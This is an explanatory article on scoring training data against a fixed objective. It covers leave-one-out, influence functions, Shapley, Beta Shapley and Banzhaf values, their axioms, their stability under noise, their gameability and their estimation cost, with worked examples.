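# Scoring training data against a fixed objective: Shapley values and training-dynamics diagnostics

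## What it means to score a training example against a fixed objective

Data valuation gives each training example or dataset a number for its contribution to a trained machine-learning model's performance. Engineers use the numbers to find wrong labels, choose training data, divide money among the people who supplied the data, and trace a model's harmful behaviour to the examples behind it. The subject has roots in the 1970s, when statisticians studied how far a single outlier could pull a fitted regression line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) follows that work through to neural networks and treats "data valuation", "data attribution" and "influence analysis" as names for one subject. It also stresses that an example's effect exists only "with respect to some specific perspective", since the same example can help one model at one task and harm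 another model at a different task.

### How supervised training works

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with an output, called the label. In a hospital's data on 1,000 patients, for instance, each input might be a patient's record and each label whether that patient developed heart disease. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a record into a prediction.

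Training adjusts the parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction on an example lies from the label, and it equals zero when the two agree. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises, so a small move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. At each update step the computer draws a small batch $B$ of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters $\theta$ against that average by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets:

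$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Engineers usually save the parameters at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. One can use the checkpoints to compute the model's predictions, or the gradient for a given example, at each checkpoint without retraining.

The hospital wants the model to work on patients it has not seen yet, so it keeps some labelled patients out of training and measures the model on them. These held-out examples, called the target set here and the validation set in many papers, define the fixed objective. Once the target set has guided decisions about which data to keep, the model's performance on it will overstate how well the model does on new patients, so the final test needs a separate group of patients.

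A single training example can greatly change a fitted model, depending on the objective. In *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, twenty points lie on the line $y = 2x$ until a typing error changes one label to 10,000. The slope that minimises the squared error then rises from 2.00 to 22.88, while the slope that minimises the absolute error stays at 2.00.

### Three ingredients

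*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced a valuation method called Data Shapley. It argued that value has meaning in supervised learning only once the training set, the learning algorithm and the measure of the model's performance are fixed. An example's value may change if any of these changes.

Their example is the 1,000 heart patients. Suppose the hospital trains a small neural network to predict who will get the disease and measures its accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on other patients. Each record has a value for that purpose. If the hospital instead wants to predict the age at which the disease begins, the values should change. A patient who fell ill unusually young might be just one more positive case for the first model but one of very few examples of early disease for the second.

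A training example's score depends on the performance measure, even when the task stays the same. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a town with 25 snowy days in a century, where a model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate. If the measure is accuracy, all the snowy days in the training set together can improve that model by at most 0.07 of a percentage point. A measure that penalised missed snowfalls would make the same days the most valuable in the set.

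An example's score depends on the learning algorithm. In the textbook demonstration, the mistyped label does enormous damage to one fitting procedure and none to the other. The score also depends on the rest of the training set, because examples can substitute for one another. A patient's record, for instance, is worth less when the hospital already has fifty similar ones.

*Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, a later survey by Sim, Xu and Low, keeps the same three ingredients and catalogues the performance measures that researchers have used. Performance on a held-out set separates data that improve a model from data that make it worse, which many of the other measures cannot do. However, several owners who pool their data may not agree on one held-out set, since whoever picks it influences how much each owner earns. The survey therefore also lists measures that need no held-out set, such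 as how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, or how diverse the data are.

### Utility, marginal contribution and leave-one-out

The utility function $U$ combines the second and third ingredients. It takes a subset $S$ of the training data and returns the performance, on the target set, of a model trained on $S$ alone. The marginal contribution of example $i$ to $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins it:

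$$U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$$

The simplest value uses one marginal contribution only. The leave-one-out value of an example is the utility of the full training set $D$ minus the utility of the same set without the example:

$$U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose the utility for the twenty points is minus the absolute error at a single held-out point, $x = 10$, whose true label is 20. With all twenty points, the squared-error line predicts 228.8, so the utility is −208.8. Without the mistyped point, the line is exact and the utility is 0, so that point's leave-one-out value is −208.8. The clean points get positive values, but the sizes vary widely because some do more than others to limit how far the mistyped point raises the line. The point at $x = 20$ gets +33.8, and the one at $x = 1$ gets +0.07.

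With the absolute-error line, every point gets a score of exactly zero. Removing any single point, mistyped or clean, leaves the line unchanged, even though the nineteen clean points together are the whole reason the line is right.

The same thing happens in realistic data. Sim and colleagues note that if two owners contribute identical datasets to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar known ones, leave-one-out gives both owners zero. Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. Leave-one-out located the errors reasonably well for a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), but only about as well as random inspection for a spam filter and a small image network.

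Leave-one-out also takes a lot of compute, since it requires $n+1$ training runs for $n$ examples, or 1,001 for the hospital. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that modern training is random. The starting parameters and batch order vary, so two runs on identical data can disagree about the same patient, and this noise can easily hide the effect of one deletion. Estimating every example's value to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ models.

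Researchers disagree about how much weight to give leave-one-out values. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes leave-one-out as the most direct and conceptually faithful approach, and treats most other methods as approximations to it that need less computation. *f-INE* (2025) describes it as a single marginal contribution, less comprehensive than methods that cover every subset. Each view is right for a different question. The leave-one-out value is by definition the effect of deleting one record from a particular dataset. But when records can replace each other, dividing credit among them also requires looking at smaller subsets, where redundancy does not yet hide a record's contribution. The Shapley value does this by averaging an example's marginal contributions over all subsets, with equal total weight on each subset size.

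Influence functions use calculus to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, work out how the parameters that minimise the average training loss would shift if one example $z$ counted for slightly more in that average. The shift is $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ per unit of extra weight, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Deleting $z$ lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted change in the loss on a held-out example is $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. For a logistic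 regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang took the 500 training examples with the largest predicted influence on one test digit, retrained without each in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), the agreement fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

### What a score depends on

Researchers publish many scores under similar names, and the most useful way to tell them apart is to check what information each one uses.

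Some scores depend on a held-out target, including leave-one-out values, influence functions, Shapley values and gradient-matching scores, which compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the target examples. If the hospital replaces its held-out patients with patients from another city, all of these scores can change. The target set can be small. *CAVA* (2026) uses a small clean set to detect faulty labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, shrinking that set from 2,000 images to 50 lowered the detection score only from 0.994 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

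A learning-history score depends instead on the example's own label and the loss on that example during training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability that the model gives to each example's label after every epoch, then use the average and spread of those probabilities as scores. The method uses no held-out set, so choosing new held-out patients would not change the scores, but correcting a patient's diagnosis would change that patient's score. Each score describes how the model did on that example during training, and whether the example helped with anything else has to be tested separately.

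Task-agnostic scores use neither a target set nor task labels. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores a passage of text by how far training on it moves a language model towards its final parameters. The model is trained to predict the text itself, so nobody has to label the text or choose a benchmark. Scores for pretraining data, the broad mass of data a model learns from in its long first stage of training, can still depend on a task. *InfCLIP* (2026), for example, selects image-caption pairs for pretraining by their estimated usefulness for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs.

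The phrase "training dynamics" is confusing because it covers methods of the first two kinds. Swayamdipta and colleagues use it for the model's changing confidence in an example's own label. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which also follows a model through training but adds up how much each example's updates reduced the loss on a chosen test example.

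TracIn can produce both kinds of score. Replacing the test example with the training example itself gives the example's self-influence, which involves no held-out target. A wrongly labelled example usually raises the loss on held-out cases, so it gets a low or negative score against them. But it strongly reduces the loss on its own wrong label, so its self-influence is high. Labelling errors therefore tend to appear at the bottom of a ranking by held-out influence and at the top of a ranking by self-influence.

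### What people use the scores for

Finding label errors is the most common test, since researchers can plant errors and count how many a method recovers. Pruthi and colleagues switched 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. The first fifth of the examples ranked by self-influence contained more than 80% of the errors. For influence functions and a third method, the first fifth contained less than half. The ranking only gives an order for a person to check the labels in.

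Data selection uses the scores to decide what to train on. Ghorbani and Zou built a training set of 1,155 skin-lesion pictures from web image searches, at almost no cost, and valued each picture against photographs that experts had taken and labelled. They then deleted the pictures with negative values, gave more weight to those with high values, and retrained. Accuracy on a separate set of 400 expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, a clear gain but still poor for a seven-way diagnosis.

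Using data values to set payments is more contentious. Sim and colleagues describe data marketplaces and joint training projects in which owners would be paid according to the value of their data. Ghorbani and Zou open their paper with the question of fair compensation, but they decline to recommend paying people exactly what their data values imply, because those values leave out matters such as privacy. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a similar caution about image generators, where the same estimates might also be used in copyright disputes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

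When the goal is to trace harmful behaviour, the target set contains instances of that behaviour, and a high score counts against an example. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes the filtering of toxic and biased training data among three tests for language models, and no method was best on all three. A score can also seem to identify the cause of a behaviour when it has not. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a language model during reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own outputs, and then tried to find the responsible training steps. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method that used the behaviour as its target.

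## The Shapley value of a training example and its reweighted versions

Leave-one-out credits an example only with what it adds when every other example is already in the dataset, while the Shapley value credits it with what it adds at every stage of building the dataset. Lloyd Shapley devised the value in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a reward together and have to divide it. Ghorbani and Zou treat training as such a game, where the examples are the players and the reward of any group of them is its utility $U$.

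For a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, the Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of size $|S|$ that leave out $i$, so dividing by it gives the average of $i$'s marginal contributions at each subset size. The factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ possible sizes, from 0 to $n-1$.

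Suppose the training examples arrive one at a time in random order, and we retrain the model after each arrival and credit the new example with the change in utility. Example $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position, and if it arrives in position $k$, every set of $k-1$ other examples is equally likely to have come before it. These probabilities match the weights in the formula, so the Shapley value is an example's average credit over all $n!$ orders. Computing it exactly requires training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets, so in practice people average over a random sample of orders.

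### A game with duplicate data

Take three data sources and a model that scores 0 with no data. Sources 1 and 2 hold the same data, and the model scores 2/3 with either or both of them. Source 3 holds different data, which earn a score of 1/3 alone. Any group that contains source 3 and at least one of the others scores 1. This is what each source adds when it arrives, in each of the six possible orders:

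| Order of arrival | Source 1 adds | Source 2 adds | Source 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Whichever duplicate comes first adds 2/3, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

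Leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 1/3. Sources 1 and 2 are duplicates, so removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by two thirds. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, so the values of the two duplicates add up to that loss. But they don't distinguish this case from one with three unrelated sources that each add 1/3 to any group.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other formula satisfies four conditions, called axioms.

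*Null player.* An example that does not change the utility of any subset gets a value of zero, however much it cost to collect. Many papers use a slightly stronger version, in which an example that adds the same amount $c$ to every subset gets a value of $c$.

*Symmetry.* Two examples get the same value if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them, as exact copies do. The value doesn't depend on who collected the data or who did so first.

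*Linearity* means that if the utility is a sum of two utilities, an example's value is the sum of its values under each, and multiplying the utility by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant. This axiom has the most practical use. Accuracy is an average over the target examples, so a record's value for the whole target set is the average of its values for each target example. A hospital can value a record separately for every held-out patient, then average the results over women, or over patients above sixty, without training more models. This doesn't work for measures that are not sums over examples, such as the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are truly positive and the share of positive cases that the model flags.

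*Efficiency.* The values add up to $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$, the whole gain from training on all the data instead of none. In every order in the table, the three additions sum to 1 because each starts from the score where the previous one ended, so their averages also sum to 1. Papers often write the total as $U(D)$, which assumes that a model without data scores zero. This is rarely true when the score is accuracy. If guessing is right for 50% of the held-out patients and the trained model is right for 80%, the values of 1,000 records sum to 30 percentage points, and the average record is worth 0.03 percentage points.

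In the duplicate game, the axioms determine the Shapley values without averaging. Source 3 adds 1/3 to every group it joins, so its value is 1/3. By efficiency, the other two sources share the remaining 2/3, and by symmetry each gets 1/3.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms, and state that these fix the value up to a constant multiple. This claim is too strong, because leave-one-out also satisfies all three. In the duplicate game, leave-one-out gives the two copies equal values and gives source 3 exactly what it always adds. It fails only the efficiency axiom, since its values in that game sum to 1/3 instead of 1. The case for the Shapley value over its alternatives therefore depends on whether the values need to add up to the total.

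### Dropping efficiency

Efficiency is attractive when there is a fixed sum to divide, but Kwon and Zou (2022) argue in *Beta Shapley* that it is mostly unnecessary in machine learning. For example, someone looking for wrong labels uses only the order of the values, and multiplying every Shapley value by ten changes the total but not the order. Wang and Jia (2022) add in *Data Banzhaf* that the utility seldom corresponds to money.

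A ranking does not need values that sum to a particular total, so it does not need the efficiency axiom. Dropping the axiom leaves open which ranking is best, because it allows not only multiples of the Shapley value but also other values that order the data differently. Payment does not strictly need efficiency either, since a buyer can rescale any set of values to fit the budget. But the rescaling factor depends on the utility function, so rescaling breaks linearity, and payments computed separately for each target example would no longer add up to the payment for the whole target set.

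The values that satisfy the other three axioms are the semivalues. Wang and Jia cite a 1981 theorem by Dubey, Neyman and Weber, which shows that every semivalue is a weighted average of the form

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, \Delta_j(i)$$

Here $\Delta_j(i)$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ to subsets of $j-1$ other examples, and the weights $w_j$ average to 1. Setting every weight to 1 gives the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on $j=n$ gives leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total for every utility function must be identical, so these totals determine the weights.

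Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* uses a stricter list of axioms. It adds monotonicity, under which an example that never lowers the utility cannot get a negative value, and consistency, under which adding a useless example to the dataset leaves all the other values unchanged. The values that satisfy the full list are called semivalues. A semivalue is the average amount that example $i$ adds to the utility when each other example is included independently with probability $t$, and $t$ is itself drawn from a fixed distribution. Semivalues differ only in that distribution. For the Shapley value, $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for leave-one-out, $t$ is always 1. Choosing a semivalue therefore means choosing how much other data is present when an example's contribution is measured.

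### Beta Shapley: more weight on small subsets

Kwon and Zou think that the Shapley value gives too much weight to large subsets. A model trained on many examples barely changes when one more is added. If the utility is a log-likelihood, the change is typically of order $1/|S|^2$, so it falls about a hundredfold as the subset grows from 10 examples to 100. The contribution also depends on which other examples are in the dataset. Across random draws of those examples, the variance of $\Delta_j(i)$ is about $j^2\zeta_1/n$, where $\zeta_1$ measures how much any single other example affects the contribution. In large subsets, the contribution is small compared with this variation, so helpful and harmful examples are hard to tell apart.

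The proof covers only subsets that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, and $\zeta_1$ can shrink as subsets grow, so the evidence against large subsets comes more from simulations. On synthetic data with 500 examples, the ratio of the average contribution to its standard deviation generally fell as subsets grew. Kwon and Zou also took 200 examples from each of several real datasets and flipped 10% of the labels. With small subsets, the flipped examples contributed clearly less than the clean ones, but the two groups overlapped once subsets exceeded about 150 examples.

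The proposed remedy, Beta Shapley, draws the inclusion probability $t$ from a Beta distribution with density proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$, so $t$ averages $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) gives the ordinary Shapley value. Beta(16,1) includes on average one in seventeen of the other examples, or about 12 in a dataset of 200. Beta(1,16) includes nearly all of them, so it is close to leave-one-out.

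Kwon and Zou compared these versions on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression, repeating everything 50 times. For the label test they flipped 10% of the labels, split the values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value fell below the lower cluster's centre. For the selection test they trained on a quarter of the data, giving high-valued examples a better chance of selection. These are the averages over the 15 datasets:

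| Value | Average share of other examples present | F1 for finding flipped labels | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 6% | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 20% | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 50%, all sizes equally | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 80% | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 | 0.564 |

Selecting a quarter of the data at random gave an accuracy of 0.722, so leave-one-out selection did much worse than chance. The advantage of Beta(16,1) over the Shapley value is modest, especially for selection. A more extreme version, based only on what an example adds to one other example, did not help. It found flipped labels with an F1 of 0.442, partly because models trained on so little data often failed. An existing method built specifically to find label errors scored 0.42.

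The Shapley value did slightly better than the others at one task, removing the lowest-valued points from the full dataset and retraining. Kwon and Zou explain that removal starts from the full dataset, so the relevant contributions are those to large subsets. The best weights therefore depend on what the user plans to do with the values.

### When training itself is random

Kwon and Zou used logistic regression, which gives the same model every time it trains on the same data, whereas a neural network can give a different one each time. Wang and Jia measured how this variation affects the values. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave 10% of them wrong labels, and sampled 50,000 subsets for each method. They trained a small neural network on each subset with five different random seeds, which gave five sets of values for the same images.

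For 20 of these images, they compared the rankings across the five runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so repeating the calculation with new seeds produced an almost unrelated ranking. For both methods, at any cut-off up to half the dataset, fewer than 10% of the top- or bottom-ranked images stayed in that group in all five runs.

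One remedy is to define $U(S)$ as the expected performance over the randomness of training. That makes the value well defined, but estimating it means training many models on each subset. Wang and Jia looked instead for the semivalue that noise disturbs least, and arrived at the Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf introduced it in the 1960s to measure the power of voters, and Lionel Penrose had proposed the same idea in 1946. It gives every subset equal weight:

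$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \left[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\right]$$

The Banzhaf value fixes $t$ at 1/2 in the random draw. It weights every subset equally, which is very different from weighting every size equally, because most subsets are of middling size. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, over 99% of the subsets that leave out a given patient contain between 450 and 550 others. The Banzhaf value therefore gives very small and very large subsets almost no total weight.

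In the duplicate game, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value both give each source 1/3. They differ if the score of sources 1 and 2 together rises from 2/3 to 5/6, as if their data differed slightly. Source 1 then adds 2/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to source 2, 2/3 to source 3, and 0 to sources 2 and 3 together. The Shapley value weights these four contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 0.361. The Banzhaf value weights each by 1/4, which gives 0.375. Source 3 adds 1/3 to the empty set, to source 1 and to source 2, but only 1/6 to sources 1 and 2 together.

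| Value | Sources 1 and 2, each | Source 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Shapley | 0.361 | 0.278 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.375 | 0.292 | 1.042 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.636 | 0.332 | 1.605 |

Only the Shapley values sum to 1, the score of the three sources together. Beta(16,1) puts 89% of its weight on what a source adds to the empty set, so its values are close to the sources' individual scores.

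### The safety margin

Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin against noise of any semivalue. To define the margin, suppose that adding one example to a subset gives a utility at least $\tau$ higher than adding another, on average over the subsets of each size. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the utilities that can make the semivalue rank the two examples in the wrong order. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in utility over all $2^n$ subsets.

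The margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out and $\tau\, 2^{n/2-1}$ for the Banzhaf value, and no semivalue has a larger one. The Shapley value's margin lies in between, at $\tau(n-1)/\sqrt{A}$, where $A = \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} 1/\binom{n-2}{m}$ is slightly more than 2 when there are many examples.

With 20 examples, the margins are $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $13\tau$ for the Shapley value and $512\tau$ for the Banzhaf value. Anyone trying to flip a ranking would alter the utilities of the subsets with the most weight. The Shapley value puts a lot of weight on each of the few very small and very large subsets, while the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so none is a better target than the others. Weights that alternate between odd and even subset sizes can match the Banzhaf value's margin, but there is no natural reason to use them.

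These numbers make the gap look more dramatic than it is. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so even slight noise on each subset adds up to a large total. The Banzhaf margin of $512\tau$ corresponds to noise of about $\tau/2$ per subset. The theorem also assumes the worst possible arrangement of noise, and ordinary training randomness does not concentrate on the subsets where it would do most harm. Wang and Jia list this as a limitation, but defend the worst-case assumption on the grounds that nobody can work out the actual noise for every subset, even in very simple models.

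### Reusing every sample

The Banzhaf value has a more practical advantage, which is a very economical estimator. Build random subsets by including each example with probability 1/2, train a model on each, and record its score. The estimate for example $i$ is the average score of the subsets that contain $i$ minus the average score of those that do not:

$$\hat\phi_i = \bar U_{\text{with } i} - \bar U_{\text{without } i}$$

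In the altered game, the four groups that include source 1 have scores of 2/3, 5/6, 1 and 1, which average 0.875. The four without it have scores of 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 1, which average 0.5. The difference is 0.375, as before. The same eight scores give the values of sources 2 and 3.

Every trained model is used to estimate the value of every example, so estimating all $n$ values to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log n$ models. Sampling separately for each example takes about $n$ times as many. Wang and Jia show that the Shapley value cannot be written as such a difference of two plain averages.

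This estimator probably explains part of the stability result. The 50,000 subsets that Wang and Jia sampled for the Shapley value make up only about 25 random orders of 2,000 images, so each image's value was an average of about 25 noisy contributions, whereas each Banzhaf value used all 50,000 scores. The Banzhaf rankings correlated at 0.856 across the five runs, against 0.038 for the Shapley rankings, but that compares two estimators as well as two definitions of value. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their estimators affect the result and say they used the best one known for each value.

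### Is a stable value a better value?

Wang and Jia tested the Banzhaf value on 13 classification datasets, using neural networks trained on 200 to 2,000 examples. When they weighted each training example by its value, the Banzhaf weights gave the highest accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, including one tie with the Shapley weights. The margins were often small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf weights, 63.5% with Shapley weights and 60.9% with equal weights.

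Wang and Jia's results for finding wrong labels are weaker than their summary suggests. They flipped 10% of the labels, flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples, and report that the Banzhaf value performed best overall. It had the highest F1 on six of the 13 datasets, but its average F1 over all 13 was 0.329, slightly below the Shapley value's 0.348. On the Wind dataset, the Shapley value scored 0.57 and the Banzhaf value 0.36.

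Li and Yu tested weighted Banzhaf values, which fix $t$ at some number $w$ other than 1/2. They calculated values for 20 datasets, with ten random seeds each, and tried 21 settings of $w$ from 0 to 1. On 19 of the 20 datasets, some other setting gave more consistent rankings than the Banzhaf value. The best setting ranged from 0 to 0.85 across datasets. The Shapley value's rankings were again unstable, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.325. Picking the best of 21 settings after the fact exaggerates the gains from weighting, so their size is less informative than the spread of the best settings.

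Li and Yu also propose an explanation for the spread. They model the noise in a subset's score as a product of random factors, one per example, whose variance depends on whether the example is in the subset. If present examples add more noise, larger subsets are noisier and the most stable $w$ is below 1/2. If absent examples add more, it is above 1/2. The Banzhaf value is the most stable when the two variances are equal. They could check this model against real training noise only on datasets of ten examples, where it predicted the most stable $w$ well.

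In their label test, the setting that gave the most consistent rankings was not always the best at finding errors. With 20% of the labels flipped, $w = 0.05$ found the flipped labels best on 13 of the 20 datasets, so the most useful contributions there were those to subsets of about a twentieth of the data. On the handwritten-digit dataset optdigits, $w = 0.05$ gave an F1 of 0.852, against 0.701 for the Banzhaf value and 0.513 for the Shapley value. On the 2dplanes dataset, $w = 0.80$ gave the most consistent rankings, but $w = 0.05$ found the most errors. This fits Kwon and Zou's finding that wrong labels show up most clearly in small subsets, and it holds here even though training was random.

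### What the axioms leave open

The four axioms fix the weights on an example's marginal contributions, but the contributions, and therefore the example's value, depend on a utility function that someone has to choose. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that several parts of this choice are usually arbitrary.

Shapley values depend on the scale of the score. Squaring every score in the original duplicate game keeps the groups in the same order, so anyone using the scores to pick the best model would pick the same one. But it changes the Shapley values from 1/3 each to 0.296, 0.296 and 0.407. Taking square roots instead gives 0.343, 0.343 and 0.315. Source 3 is the most valuable under squaring and the least valuable under square roots, though the data and models are the same. The same choice arises in practice when a regression model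 is measured by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. Diehl and Wilson found that switching between the two moved the typical example's rank substantially, under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value.

Leave-one-out avoids this problem. Its ranking depends only on which deletion leaves the worst model, and rescaling the scores cannot change that.

Another arbitrary choice is how to handle very small subsets. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so the utility of such a subset is undefined, yet a tenth of the weight in every Shapley value falls on contributions to subsets of that size. The analyst could use a different fitting method for these subsets or assign them zero utility. Both choices are defensible, but they give different values. OpenDataVal,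 a widely used software package, ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default, whatever the model or data.

Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a subset counts as untrained, from zero up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, the median person's Shapley payout could differ by about five times the average payout between the least and most favourable settings. The Banzhaf rankings barely changed, since the Banzhaf value gives small subsets almost no weight. Data cleaning was less affected, with between 2% and 5% of examples moving in or out of the lowest-valued tenth across all the choices they tested. When the values determine payment, though, a buyer who wants to favour one supplier can calculate them under several reasonable utility functions and publish the version that best suits that supplier. Diehl and Wilson show that this search adds little computation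 to the valuation.

The choice of performance measure can also change how examples rank. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued 100 training examples from each of eight datasets by accuracy and by F1 score. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. For the Shapley value, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples that ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other. The Banzhaf value gave a higher correlation than the Shapley value on seven of the eight datasets, including the credit data (0.87), but a lower one on the Pol dataset (0.40 against 0.67).

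Tamine and colleagues trace the Banzhaf value's steadiness to subset size. On the Titanic passenger data, contributions measured by the underlying components of accuracy and F1 agreed best for medium-sized subsets, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. On the breast cancer data, they agreed at every size, and the choice of semivalue hardly mattered.

Each axiom can also be disputed on its own. Symmetry rewards copying. If sources 1 and 3 were the only ones, they would get 2/3 and 1/3. If source 2 then joins with a copy of source 1's data, it takes half of source 1's share while adding nothing to the final score. Economists have studied values that drop symmetry and give some players more weight than others. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a patient whose record is useless, even though that patient may have given as much time and accepted as much privacy risk as anyone else.

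The least core, which Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed for valuing data, is an alternative to the Shapley value that gives up linearity. As Wang and Jia describe it, the least core divides the full score so that no group falls too far short of what it could score on its own. In the altered game, it gives each source 1/3. Sources 1 and 2 then each fall 1/3 short of the 2/3 they could score alone, and no other division makes the largest shortfall smaller. Raising the joint score of sources 1 and 2 from 2/3 to 5/6 doesn't change this division, because the pair falls only 1/6 short. The same change moves Shapley credit from source 3 to sources 1 and 2. Both methods divide the whole score, treat the duplicates alike and give useless data nothing. The choice between them depends on whether it matters more that values add up across target examples or that no supplier would do much better by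 leaving.

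## Estimating the values by retraining, and what it costs

The Shapley formula gives some weight to every subset of the $n$ training examples, so computing even one example's exact value generally takes $2^n$ trainings, one for each subset. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, that number has 302 digits. All practical methods therefore estimate the values.

### Truncated Monte Carlo

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling orders of arrival. Their method, truncated Monte Carlo, begins with one training on the full dataset to find $U(D)$, and then repeats these steps:

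1. Shuffle the examples into a random order and record the score of a model with no data.
2. Add the next example, retrain on everything added so far, and credit the example with the change in score.
3. Once the score comes within a set tolerance of $U(D)$, stop retraining and credit all the remaining examples with zero.
4. Add these credits to each example's running average, and draw a new order unless the averages have settled.

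Without the third step, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The third step adds a small bias but saves most of the computation. Any score measured on the target set is uncertain because the set is finite. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by checking how much the score varies when they redraw the target examples at random, and they see little point in measuring gains smaller than this variation. Gains also shrink as the training set grows, so the third step skips the training runs with the most data, which take the longest.

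Truncation gives zero to an example that arrives late, even if its wrong label would have lowered the score slightly. The estimate therefore gives more weight to contributions to small subsets, as Beta Shapley does deliberately. This may do little harm when the aim is to find wrong labels, which are easiest to detect in small subsets.

Ghorbani and Zou checked the method against exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, using logistic regression. The Pearson correlation between the estimated and exact values, where 1 is a perfect linear match, was between 0.984 and 0.995. For 100 and 1,000 examples, they could only compare truncated estimates with untruncated ones. Stopping every order after a quarter of the examples gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the two.

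### Replacing each retraining with one update

The same paper offers a cheaper variant, Gradient Shapley, for models that train by gradient descent. For each random order, it starts from random parameters and makes one update per example:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \alpha \nabla \ell(z_j;\theta_{j-1})$$

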